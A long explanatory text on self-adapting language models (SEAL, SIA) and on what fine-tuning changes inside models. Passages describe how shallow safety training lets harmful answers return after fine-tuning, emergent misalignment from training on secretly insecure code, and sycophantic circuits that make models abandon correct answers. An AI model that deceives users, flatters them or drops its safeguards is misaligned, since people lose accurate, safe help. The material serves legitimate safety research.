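The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote an agent's code but left the language model's weights unchanged. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that lets a model influence changes to its own weights. When the model receives a new passage or task, it writes a "self-edit", which may be a list of restated facts, a set of questions and answers, or settings for a training run. Ordinary fine-tuning software then uses the self-edit to train the model.

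### From a passage to a new answer

Suppose a passage about an invented town reads: "Brackwater's first library opened in 1911. Anna Pell, who owned the brewery, paid for it on condition that it opened on Sundays." A model that has never seen the passage can only guess who paid for the library.

1. *Write.* The software puts the passage in the model's context and asks for a list of its implications. The model might write "Anna Pell paid for Brackwater's first library", "In 1911 Anna Pell owned the brewery" and "People who worked all week could visit the library on Sundays".
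2. *Train.* The software treats each line as a separate training document, adds the original passage, and fine-tunes the model on all of them.
3. *Test.* The software takes the passage out of the context and asks who paid for the library. If the training worked, the model answers "Anna Pell" from its weights.

The fine-tuning uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of extra numbers. Adding these numbers to the original weights gives the updated model, and removing them restores the old one.

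### The two loops

These three steps form the inner loop. The outer loop uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that scored well. Here the output is the self-edit, and the score is how much the model improved by training on it.

In the experiment on facts, each round of the outer loop used 50 passages. The model wrote five self-edits for each passage, and the software fine-tuned three fresh copies of the model on each self-edit, using different random settings. It then tested each copy on questions about the passage. For each passage, the software kept the self-edit with the best average score and discarded all the copies. It then fine-tuned the original model on the 50 selected self-edits, so that the model would write more like them. One round took 750 inner fine-tuning runs and about six hours on two high-end graphics chips.

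The outer loop tries to make the following quantity as small as possible:

*L*(*θ*) = −E₁[ E₂[ *r*(*SE*, *τ*, *θ*) ] ]

- *θ* is the model's current weights.
- E₁ is an average over the training tasks. Each task is a pair (*C*, *τ*), where *C* is the context, such as a passage, and *τ* is the test that goes with it, such as questions with their correct answers.
- *SE* is a self-edit that the model with weights *θ* writes after reading *C*, and E₂ is an average over the self-edits it might write.
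- *r* is the reward. It is 1 if training on the self-edit improves the model's score on *τ*, and 0 otherwise. In the experiment on facts, only the best of the five self-edits counted as a success.
- The minus sign means that lowering *L* raises the average reward.

The reward depends on *θ* because the same self-edit can teach one model something another already knows. The software therefore has to score self-edits with the current version of the model rather than reuse scores from an earlier one.

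Gradient training needs to know how *L* responds to a nudge in each weight, but the software cannot calculate this for a test score. Zweiger and colleagues therefore treat each reward as a fixed number. With *N* passages and *M* self-edits for each, this gives

gradient of *L* ≈ −(1/*NM*) × Σ *r* × gradient of log *p*(*SE* | *C*)

where *p*(*SE* | *C*) is the probability that the model writes that self-edit after reading *C*, and Σ adds up all the self-edits. A self-edit with a reward of 0 drops out of the sum. What remains is ordinary fine-tuning on the successful ones. The researchers also tried two more elaborate reinforcement-learning methods, but found the training unstable.

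### Learning facts from passages

The first experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, and passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset based on Wikipedia articles. The model can answer questions about these passages when it has them in its context. The researchers tested whether it could answer without them, with 974 questions about 200 passages that were not used in the outer loop. GPT-4.1, a much larger model from OpenAI, graded the answers against reference answers.

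In one version of the test, the software trained the model on a single passage, asked that passage's questions, and went back to the starting weights for the next one. In the other, it trained the model once on material for all 200 passages. The paper's first version, from June 2025, gives these percentages of correct answers:

| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
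|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and self-edits, before the outer loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and text by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and self-edits, after the outer loop (SEAL) | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone had almost no effect, probably because the passage states each fact only once, while a list of implications repeats the facts in several forms, some closer to the wording of a question. When the model trained on one passage at a time, its own restatements added about 6 points, and the outer loop added another 7.

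The small model's text was about as useful as GPT-4.1's. SEAL led by 0.7 points, or about seven questions out of 974, which is too small a difference to show that its text was better. Its larger lead on 200 passages may have disappeared when the paper was revised. SLT Creative's *Self-Adapting Language Models (SEAL)*, a secondary summary probably based on the paper's expanded version, gives 59.4% for GPT-4.1's text and a slightly lower score for SEAL.

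The wording of the request also had a large effect on the score. When the researchers asked for "a long list" of implications instead of "a list", the model scored 49.3% without any outer loop, higher than SEAL's score with the original request. Asking the model to rewrite the passage in a few different ways gave 49.4%. The outer loop still improved on these scores, reaching a best result of 55.6% with the rewriting request. Zweiger and colleagues report that the outer loop added roughly 6 to 11 points for every request they tried, but by their own figures the "long list" request gained only 2.5 points over two rounds. With the original request, much of what the outer loop taught the model was to write more, and adding the word "long" to the request had a similar effect.

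Even the best version got 44% of the questions wrong. For a single passage, putting the text in the context, as chatbot memory features do, is simpler and more reliable. Training facts into the weights would be more useful for material too large to fit in the context window.

### Choosing settings for puzzles

In the second experiment, the model controlled the training settings instead of the text. The experiment used puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of grids that follow a hidden rule and must produce the output for a new grid. The model was Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about 1 billion weights.

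Here a self-edit was a set of training settings. The model answered four yes-or-no questions about adding altered copies of the examples, such as resized ones, to the training data. It also chose which tokens counted towards the error, the size of the training steps, and the number of passes through the data. The software fine-tuned the model on the puzzle's examples with these settings and then prompted it for the missing grid.

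The outer loop ran for one round on 11 puzzles, with 15 self-edits for each. The researchers then had the model fill in the form five times for each of 8 new puzzles, which made 40 attempts. The success rates were:

- 0% with the examples in the context and no training,
- 20% (8 attempts) with settings the model chose before the outer loop,
- 72.5% (29 attempts) with settings it chose afterwards,
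- 100% with settings chosen by people.

The last figure follows from the design, because the researchers picked only puzzles that this small model could solve with good settings. The results are therefore weak evidence of its ability on ARC puzzles in general. One fixed group of settings, chosen by people, also solved all 8 puzzles, so the model could have improved by learning one good way to fill in the form, without fitting its choices to each puzzle.

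### Why the updates do not simply add up

In both experiments, the software started every new task from the same weights. It discarded the version that had learned about Brackwater after the test, so that version never learned a second passage.

Zweiger and colleagues also tried keeping the updates. They applied up to eight self-edits in sequence, retesting the model after each one on everything it had learned so far. Its scores on earlier material fell gradually as the edits accumulated, but did not collapse.

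This is catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because the old and new material depend on the same weights. A network with only two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, can show how. It multiplies two inputs by these weights and adds the results. Both weights start at 1, so for the old input (1, 1) it gives 2, which is correct. Someone then trains it to give 3 for the new input (1, 0). The second input is zero, so *w*₂ has no effect on the error and stays at 1, while *w*₁ rises to 3. The network now gives the right answer for the new input but 4 for the old one. Weights of 3 and −1 would have given the right answer for both, but training didn't find them because it measured the error only on the new example.

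The simplest remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones, but this takes more computation as the old material grows, and someone has to keep all of it. For SEAL, Zweiger and colleagues suggest changing the reward so that the outer loop penalises self-edits that harm earlier answers, or restricting each update to changes that leave earlier knowledge intact. They had not tested either idea.

VentureBeat's *Self improving language models are becoming reality with MIT's updated SEAL* reports that the expanded paper uses reinforcement learning more effectively to reduce forgetting, but doesn't say by how much. In the same article, Jyothish Pari, one of the lead researchers, says that reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning, and describes combining that finding with SEAL as future work. MIT News' *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge*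 still lists forgetting as a limitation, and quotes Adam Zweiger, the other lead researcher, as saying that fully deployed self-adapting models are "still far off".

Continued training can also damage a network's ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare et al., 2024) showed this by training networks on long sequences of tasks, including telling apart pairs of image categories. With standard training methods, the networks became worse at learning each new task, until a deep network learned no better than a shallow one. A network with this problem may do badly on the newest task even when it doesn't need to remember the old ones.

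Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a small fraction of the network's least-used units to random values so that later training can use them. The networks they studied were image recognizers and controllers for simulated robots, all much smaller than a language model. SEAL's series of eight edits is too short to show whether a language model that kept training itself would lose plasticity in the same way.

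### SIA: scaffold and weights in one loop

*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the company Hexo Labs, combines weight changes with scaffold changes. The agent that does the task runs on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. A second model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the full record of each attempt and then either rewrites the agent's scaffold or starts a round of reinforcement learning on the agent's weights, for which it also picks the training method. In all three experiments it began with the scaffold and switched to the weights when progress stalled.

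| Task | First scaffold | Best earlier result | Scaffold changes only | Scaffold and weight changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assign one of 191 charges to a Chinese criminal case (accuracy) | 13.5% | 45.0% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Write a fast graphics-chip program for a step in protein-structure prediction (1,500 ÷ running time in microseconds) | 0.105 | 1.292 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
| Fill in missing gene measurements (1 = perfect) | 0.048 | 0.240 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

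Hebbar and colleagues conclude that weight updates give the model knowledge that scaffold changes cannot supply. Their best evidence is the chip program. Scaffold changes barely improved it, but its running time fell from 12,483 to 1,017 microseconds after the weight updates. The task has no separate test set, but optimising speed directly was reasonable because the gowas a single fast program.

The legal result is much less secure. Hebbar and colleagues describe the 913 test cases as held out, but they also say they calculated the training reward by running the model's classification programs on those cases. Training could therefore have favoured programs that suited these cases by chance, so the 70.1% may be too high. *SIA-W*, a conference abstract about what appears to be the same system, reports a gain of 16 points over scaffold changes alone, compared with 20.1 in the preprint.

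The gene result doesn't support the conclusion either. The improvement came from two lines of code that replace negative estimates with zero and round the rest to whole numbers, since a cell cannot contain half a molecule. The training led the agent to an idea that the scaffold changes had missed, but a scaffold edit could have added the same two lines.

The preprint includes no comparison that changed the weights but kept the scaffold the same, and none that gave the scaffold changes as much extra computing as the training used, so it is hard to say how much of the gain depended on changing the weights. Hebbar and colleagues also warn that both kinds of change are meant to raise the same automatic score, so the scaffold and the weights may together become good at that score and fail when either one changes.

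One method available to SIA's trainers is relevant to forgetting because it penalises the model for drifting away from its original behaviour. Claude tends to choose it when a model is already good at a task and the main danger is damage to its other abilities. The preprint mentions this pattern from wider use of the system, but none of the three reported tasks used the method.

### What the model decides

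The five questions separate the model's part in these systems from that of the researchers' code:

| | SEAL, facts | SEAL, puzzles | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed? | Weights | Weights | Scaffold and weights |
| Who proposed it? | The model, by writing the training text | The model, by choosing from a list of settings | Claude Sonnet 4.6, a different model |
| Who or what applied it? | The researchers' fine-tuning code | The researchers' fine-tuning code | Claude for the scaffold, training software for the weights |
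| Who decided to keep it? | The researchers' code | The researchers' code | Claude and the step limit, guided by a fixed automatic score |
| Did it last? | Only until the next passage, except in the series of edits | Only until the next puzzle | As files for that one task |

The outer loop's updates to SEAL did last, since each round started from the weights the previous round produced. The software selected the best-performing self-edits and trained the model on them, so the model did not propose these updates directly.

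People also decided more in the experiment on facts than some descriptions suggest. The researchers wrote the request, chose the passages and searched for the best training settings, and the questions that determined the reward came with the dataset. The model wrote only the text. MIT News says the model can choose its training data, how fast it learns and how many passes it makes, but it had all three choices only in the puzzle experiment.

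SEAL differs from ordinary training on computer-generated text, which companies already do, because its outer loop rewards text for improving this particular model. A sceptic could say that it makes little difference which model wrote the text. The near-tie with GPT-4.1 supports this view, and Zweiger and colleagues point out that one model could write self-edits for another. However, the outer loop did train a small model to write material that helped it about as much as a much larger model's did, and the skill carried over to passages it had not practised on. As with the Darwin Gödel Machine, software tests each change, and SEAL then trains the model on the changes that worked. VentureBeat quotes Pari as saying that larger models write better self-edits, but that the team has not tested whether the skill transfers to entirely new subjects.

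SEAL also depends on its researchers for this measurement. The outer loop needs questions with known answers, which most text lacks, and each self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds to test. Once the outer loop has finished, the model can write self-edits for new passages without any questions, but then nothing checks whether an update helped. Zweiger and colleagues propose that the model could write its own test questions while it has the passage in its context. This would remove the need for human-written questions, but the test might not catch the model's misreadings. If the model took the Brackwater passage to mean that Anna Pell had sold the brewery, it might write that into both the training text and the answer key, and its score would rise as it learned the mistake.

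## What fine-tuning changes inside a model

After a model learns from SEAL's fine-tuning who paid for Brackwater's library, it may recall that fact with the same internal parts it uses for every other fact. Researchers have to look inside the model to find out whether training has altered those parts.

### Three grades of change

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads and neurons. Attention heads move information between tokens, so a head working on the last word of a sentence can bring in information from the first. Neurons then process each token's information separately. A circuit is a group of these parts, with the connections between them, that does one job, such as finding an object mentioned earlier in a sentence.

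New behaviour can come from changes of three grades:

- The model uses an existing mechanism more or less than before. A model that already writes French might learn to answer every question in French.
- The model gains a new mechanism within the same architecture. Its weights come to carry out a calculation that no part of it carried out before.
- The model gains a new architecture.

Fine-tuning changes only a model's weights, so it cannot produce a new architecture. Researchers don't yet know whether it builds new mechanisms or adjusts old ones, and they have four main ways to find out.

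| Test | What researchers do | What they see if the old mechanism survives |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | Train a simple classifier to read some quantity from the hidden states | The classifier can still read what the old behaviour needed |
| Pruning | Set a few neurons or weights to zero | The old behaviour comes back |
| Transplanting | Copy a component's output from one model into the other while both process the same text | The component works in the other model |
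| Retraining | Train the tuned model on the old task and count the steps | The old behaviour returns faster than in a model that never had it |

Each test can mislead. A probe may find information that the model never uses, and a failed transplant may only mean that the two models encode the same information differently. Studies that combine several tests are therefore more convincing.

### A thin wrapper over old abilities

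By 2023, users had found many prompts that made safety-trained models do what the training was supposed to prevent, which suggested that the old abilities were still there. Jain, Kirk and colleagues tested this in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), using small models and training data they generated themselves, so they knew what each model had learned.

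In one experiment, a model learned to count letters in strings. Nearly all its counting examples were for the letter *a*, and only one in a thousand was for *b*. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count *b* on strings that always had exactly one more *b* than *a*. The string "abbab" has two *a*s and three *b*s, so a model can reach the correct answer by counting the *b*s or by counting the *a*s and adding one. On "aabab", which has three *a*s and two *b*s, the second method gives 4 instead of 2.

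The tuned model did well only on strings that kept the pattern, which suggests it was using the shortcut. Jain and colleagues call the added part a wrapper:

new answer = *g*(*f*(*x*))

Here *f* is the old ability, counting the *a*s in the string *x*, and *g* is a small further step that adds one to the count. If this is right, removing *g* should uncover *f*. The researchers set between 5 and 15 neurons to zero, and the model went back to counting *a* correctly while its score on *b* fell. A probe could still read the number of *a*s from the model's hidden states.

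The retraining test gave less clear results. The tuned model needed about 3,000 steps to relearn to count *a* perfectly, while a comparison model that had started out counting *b* needed 4,500. When the original training had included many examples of counting *b*, the tuned model needed only 100 to 1,000 steps.

Jain and colleagues repeated the retraining test with models that write short children's stories. They trained models to include plot twists on request, then fine-tuned them to stop. After one version of this fine-tuning, a classifier found twists in 12% of the stories, the same share as for a comparison model trained without any twists. The researchers then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, the classifier found twists in 56% of stories from the model previously trained to write them and 31% from the comparison model. After 300 steps, the shares were 69% and 44%.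 By 3,000 steps, the comparison model had caught up.

The wrapper was clearest when the fine-tuning steps were a hundredth the size of those in the original training. When they were a tenth the size, the probe recovered the old count less well if the model had rarely practised the new letter. The researchers had also deliberately put the shortcut in the data, so a wrapper was enough to do well on that data.

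### The same circuit with a higher score

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) reports a related result in larger models. It compared Meta's Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions on a task about objects in boxes. Each model read seven statements such as "The apple is in Box F" and then had to complete "Box F contains the". A random guess among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time.

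To find the circuit in the original model, the researchers replaced the signals passing between heads with the signals from a scrambled prompt, and recorded how much the probability of the right answer fell. They ended up with 72 heads in four groups. One group appears to read the structure of the statements. Another works out the position of the right statement in the list, a further group passes that position to the end of the prompt, and the last group uses it to fetch the object. The researchers then disabled every other head, leaving only the circuit:

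| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of heads of the same size scored about zero. In the arithmetic models, the old circuit did better than it had in Llama-7B but fell 9 or 10 points short of the whole model, so other heads must also have contributed. When Prakash and colleagues searched those two models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included roughly all of the original 72. The extra heads did the same jobs as the old ones.

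The researchers copied the output of the object-fetching heads from a model tuned on arithmetic into Llama-7B while both models processed the same prompt. This alone raised Llama-7B to the tuned model's accuracy, which showed that the object-fetching heads were the group that had improved.

Fine-tuning had strengthened an existing mechanism and brought more attention heads into it. But the study examined only the heads and left the neurons running as normal, so it could have missed a new mechanism in the neurons. The original model could already do the task two times out of three, which also made a new mechanism less necessary.

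### Safety training in the first few tokens

Companies fine-tune models to refuse harmful requests. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how far into an answer this training has an effect. They took 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer, and ran the answers through Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, before and after safety training. At each token, they compared the two versions' predictions with a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

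*D* = Σ *p*(*v*) × ln( *p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*) )

*p*(*v*) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to token *v*, *q*(*v*) is the original model's probability for it, and Σ sums over all possible tokens. Suppose the only possible openings are "Sorry" and "Sure". If the trained model gives them 90% and 10%, and the original gives them 10% and 90%, then *D* = 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9, or about 1.76. If both models give 50% to each, *D* is 0.

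The divergence between the two versions' predictions was high for the first few tokens of the harmful answers and much lower after that.

The original models also needed very little help to behave safely. Llama-2-7B without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but only 2.1% when the researchers made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The model had learned from ordinary text that people who write "I cannot" rarely go on to do what was asked. Safety training could therefore succeed by making such openings more likely. Qi and colleagues suggest that the training put little pressure on the model to change anything else, because people who write example refusals don't start by complying.

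A change concentrated in so few tokens is easy to disturb. After ordinary fine-tuning on summaries of conversations, the share of harmful answers from the safety-trained version of Llama-2 rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. Penalising changes to the first five tokens during that fine-tuning kept the share to 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good. Gemma's safety training hardly weakened in either case.

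These measurements compare what the models output, so they show where in an answer the training took effect but reveal little about the mechanism. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined the models' hidden states. Partway through an answer, it inserted the marker that normally opens an assistant's reply, and found that the hidden states at that point separated harmful from harmless text, more clearly the longer the answer had run. The models could apparently recognise harmful content deep into an answer and still continue generating it.

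How shallow the effect is also depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a staged order of training on three models. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the staged training suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did. Qi and colleagues had already deepened the effect with a small set of examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then changes to a refusal.

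### LoRA and the effect of small weight changes

In Prakash and colleagues' results, the model tuned with LoRA and the one in which every weight could change ended up almost identical in accuracy. LoRA's economy comes from the form of the change it allows. A layer stores its weights in tables, or matrices. LoRA's extra numbers form two narrow tables, *B* and *A*, whose product the software adds to a table *W* of original weights:

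*W*(new) = *W* + *BA*

In the smallest case, *B* is a single column and *A* a single row. Take a *W* with three rows and three columns, and suppose training has produced *B* = (0.1, 0, −0.2) and *A* = (1, 2, 0). Multiplying each number in *B* by each number in *A* gives the change to all nine weights:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | +0.1 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
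| Row 3 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0 |

LoRA changes a table of weights by adding the product of two smaller tables, *B* and *A*. For a table with three rows and three columns, one column in *B* and one row in *A* contain six numbers that determine nine changes, which is a small saving. The saving is much larger for a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which has about 16.8 million weights. A LoRA update with eight columns in *B* and eight rows in *A* needs only 65,536 numbers, or about 0.4% as many. The new table has the same shape as the old one, so the architecture stays the same.

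The drawback is that all the changes follow a common pattern. For the input (1, 1, 0), the row *A* gives 1×1 + 2×1 + 0×0 = 3, and the layer's output changes by 3 × *B*, or (0.3, 0, −0.6). For the input (2, −1, 0), *A* gives 0 and the output doesn't change. *A* therefore determines which feature of the input the update responds to, and *B* determines what the layer adds when that feature is present. With eight rows, an update can respond to eight such features.

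Small changes to a model's weights can have a large effect when they push an output in the same direction. Suppose a layer computes a weighted sum of 4,000 inputs, each equal to 1, and training raises every weight by 0.001. The sum rises by 4. If the changes had random signs, they would mostly cancel, and the sum would typically move by about 0.06.

The choice of the next token can then magnify the difference. If "Sure" has a score of 2 and "Sorry" a score of 1, the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities gives "Sorry" 27%. Adding 4 to the score for "Sorry" raises that to 95%. The chosen word becomes part of the context for every later token, which is why Qi and colleagues' refusal openings could determine the rest of an answer.

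*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026), an October preprint, shows that a little training can be enough to activate a mechanism a model already has. It studied how models give up a correct answer when the user hints at a wrong one, for example with "I think the answer is B." In three models, eight attention heads accounted for most of the effect. Resetting those heads to their state without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers.

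The untuned models already followed such hints in plain text. In chat format, they rarely answered correctly even without hints, so they had few correct answers to change. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations, none of which contained a hint. In chat format, the tuned model changed correct answers to match hints at least as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples, although it also answered fewer questions correctly without hints. Resetting the same eight heads reversed 54% to 73% of these changes.

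Tuning seems to have changed the heads themselves little. When Gupta and colleagues copied two of the main sets of weights for these heads from the untuned model into the tuned one, the tuned model followed hints about as often as before. They conclude that tuning mostly affects when and how strongly a model uses the circuit. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports a similar pattern. The ten heads with the strongest early effect in the tuned Llama-3.1-8B had an average effect of 0.116, up from 0.051 before tuning. Gupta and colleagues' evidence comes mostly from multiple-choice questions, and some of their tests missed targets they had set in advance.

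### Evidence for deeper change

These studies mostly examined things that the original model could already do. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, argue that this choice favours the conclusion that fine-tuning only strengthens what is there. They picked arithmetic tasks that the untuned models did badly, such as finding least common multiples, and extracted a circuit at each of several points during fine-tuning. They measured the change with

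Δ = (1/*n*) × Σ ( *s*ₜ / *S*₀ ) × 100%

where *s*ₜ is the number of components (or connections) that entered or left the circuit between one checkpoint and the next, *S*₀ is the number in the original circuit, and *n* is the number of intervals. In three tasks, the rate for connections was two to three times the rate for components. Most of the same parts remained in use, but information took different routes between them.

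This is evidence of a new mechanism, though the method limits how much it shows. A circuit here consisted of the 5% of connections with the highest scores, so a connection counted as new when its score rose above the cut-off. Every part of a language model already receives the output of earlier layers, and fine-tuning adds no links. A "new" connection is one that has gone from mattering little to mattering a lot, so the difference between strengthening a mechanism and building one is partly a matter of degree.

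Studies of reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, suggest that the training method matters. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) compared two ways of training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the same mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate written solutions, added many new heads to the model's circuit. About half of them appeared within the first 100 steps, and most stayed active to the end. During reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, heads joined and left the circuit as the reward rose and fell, and only a few remained.

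Switching off the new heads gave mixed results. Switching off about ten of those that appeared during supervised fine-tuning cut scores on every benchmark to nearly zero. In a version of Qwen-1.5B that DeepSeek had trained by distillation, using text from a stronger model, switching off the reasoning heads lowered the score on a 2024 competition from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30. In the 7-billion-weight version, it raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%. A head can therefore become active during training without helping the model reason. Supervised fine-tuning also made Park and colleagues' model worse overall, with more new errors than newly solved problems.

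Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities at all. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that the trained model's lines of reasoning were ones the original model could already produce, though less often. The range of problems the model could solve often narrowed as training went on, but distillation could add new patterns from a stronger model. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) tried to recreate reasoning models by having the original model write the text and using signals from the trained model to steer it. It also concluded that reinforcement learning and distillation teach different things. However, the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes work in which reinforcement learning, with long enough training and periodic resets, found strategies absent from the original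 model. The disagreement may be partly due to differences in how long researchers train their models.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model a procedure that was probably not in its earlier training. Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, included three invented ciphers in their tests. They first trained models on other programs and worked examples of running them, to teach the models how a written program relates to its results. They then trained the models on the text of a new program, with no worked examples. In these experiments, one such text could replace up to 100 worked examples, although the models followed a program less reliably this way than when its text was in the context. The study measured only behaviour, so the models might have run the new ciphers by applying an existing mechanism, such as general skills for following programs, to new content.

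### Broad effects of narrow training

A small change inside a model can affect its behavior far beyond the training examples. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. The tuned model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. In a control experiment, training on equally insecure code did not have the same effect when the user in the examples asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class.

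The control suggests that the model learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly hand over bad code. Ordinary training text contains many malicious characters, so a model could fit the new examples by behaving more like one of them, which would affect its answers on every subject. OpenAI researchers gave evidence for this explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), where they found a pattern of internal activity linked to a toxic persona and could make the misbehaviour stronger or weaker by adjusting it.

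The same idea can be tested on the weights. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes how to isolate a trait. The researchers fine-tune one copy of a model on answers that show the trait, such as flattery, and another copy on answers that show its opposite. They then subtract one set of weights from the other:

*w* = *θ*₊ − *θ*₋

Suppose a model has two weights, (1.0, 2.0), and that fine-tuning moves the flattering copy to (1.3, 2.1) and the opposite copy to (0.9, 2.1). The second weight rose by 0.1 in both copies, perhaps because all the training answers were short. Subtracting the opposite copy's weights from the flattering copy's removes this shared change and leaves *w* = (0.4, 0), the direction for flattery. Adding half of *w* to the original weights gives (1.2, 2.0), a more flattering model, and subtracting half gives (0.8, 2.0), a less flattering one.

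Editing a model's weights along a particular direction needs no further gradient training once someone has found the direction. In tests, this changed both the model's tone and what it said in answer to users' claims. The changes often carried over to new situations better than those made by adjusting hidden states while the model runs. GPT-6 Astra has removed a direction from a smaller network's weights.

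The researchers also built a direction for "evilness" and compared it with the weight changes from several fine-tuning runs. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Apart from a few odd cases, the similarity scores identified the runs that had used the kind of data that makes models broadly misbehave, without the researchers having to observe the misbehaviour. This fits the idea that narrow training pushes a model towards a general character. However, the researchers tested for side effects only with narrow multiple-choice questions, and they warn that their directions may capture only the kinds of misbehaviour people can already recognise.

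### Where the wrapper picture holds

The wrapper picture is most accurate for short, gentle fine-tuning that trains a model to stop doing something or to do it in a different style. Jain and colleagues removed such a change by deleting a few neurons, though only in small models with a planted shortcut. Safety training in 2024 looked similar in models' behavior, but better training methods have since extended its effects further into the answer.

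General training that improves a skill a model already has is better described as strengthening an existing circuit than as adding a removable layer. In Prakash and colleagues' models, which were fine-tuned on arithmetic, the object-fetching heads had themselves improved, and nothing resembled a removable layer.

This account is least accurate for long supervised training and distillation, and for tasks that the original model could barely do. The circuits do change in these cases, but researchers have not agreed on how much a mechanism must change to count as new. The evidence on reinforcement learning is mixed.

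A behaviour that depends on a thin wrapper may disappear after a little more training on something unrelated. SEAL's updates could be of this kind. Zweiger and colleagues measured whether the model answered correctly, so we cannot tell from their scores whether a new fact changed the model's mechanisms or only what those mechanisms retrieve.

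## Networks built to update their weights while they run

In SEAL and SIA, training software outside the model changed the weights. Some networks instead change part of their own weights as they process an input, using a calculation built into the network. The updated weights then help produce the next answer.

### A network that can address its own weights

In most networks, a person chose the rule that changes the weights. In *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* (1993), Schmidhuber asked whether a network could run and improve its own rule. His design gives every connection a binary address, so a network with eight connections needs three digits. At each step the network outputs an address and a number, and adds the number to the weight at that address. If it outputs 101 and +0.2, the weight of connection 101 rises by 0.2.

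Another group of outputs specifies a weight to read, and the network receives that weight's value as an input at the next step. Other inputs give the network its recent errors. The connections that produce the addresses have addresses too, so the network can change the part of itself that makes the changes.

People still design much of this system. A conventional, hand-written gradient method adjusts the weights the network starts each sequence with, favouring those that make good use of its ability to modify itself. Schmidhuber called the design a thought experiment and reported no trials. He warned that it needed a lot of computation at each step and that training could easily get stuck on a poor solution.

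### Fast weights and the delta rule

Practical systems came from a simpler idea of the same period, which splits a network's weights into two kinds. The slow weights are set in training and stay fixed in use. The fast weights form a small matrix, *W*, that the network updates at every token. The slow weights compute a key *k* and a value *v* from each token. The value is the content to store, and the key is its label. Multiplying *W* by a key retrieves the value stored under it.

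The simplest way to store a pair is to add the product *vk*ᵀ to *W*, a table with one row for each number in *v* and one column for each number in *k*. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that "linear attention", a cheaper substitute for ordinary attention, does exactly this, apart from a scaling step. The weakness of pure addition is that nothing ever leaves the matrix. Their remedy was the delta rule, a method of error correction from 1960:

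*W*(new) = *W* + *η*(*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ

Here *Wk* is the value that the matrix currently returns for the key, and *η* is a step size between 0 and 1 that the network computes for each token. The rule stores only the difference between the new value and the old one. With *η* = 1 and a matrix that starts at zero, three writes go as follows:

| Write | Key *k* | Value *v* | *Wk* before | Rows of new *W* | Key (1, 0) now returns | Key (0, 1) now returns |
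|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store a value | (1, 0) | (3, 5) | (0, 0) | (3, 0), (5, 0) | (3, 5) | (0, 0) |
| Store another | (0, 1) | (2, 4) | (0, 0) | (3, 2), (5, 4) | (3, 5) | (2, 4) |
| Overwrite the first | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (3, 5) | (1, 2), (1, 4) | (1, 1) | (2, 4) |

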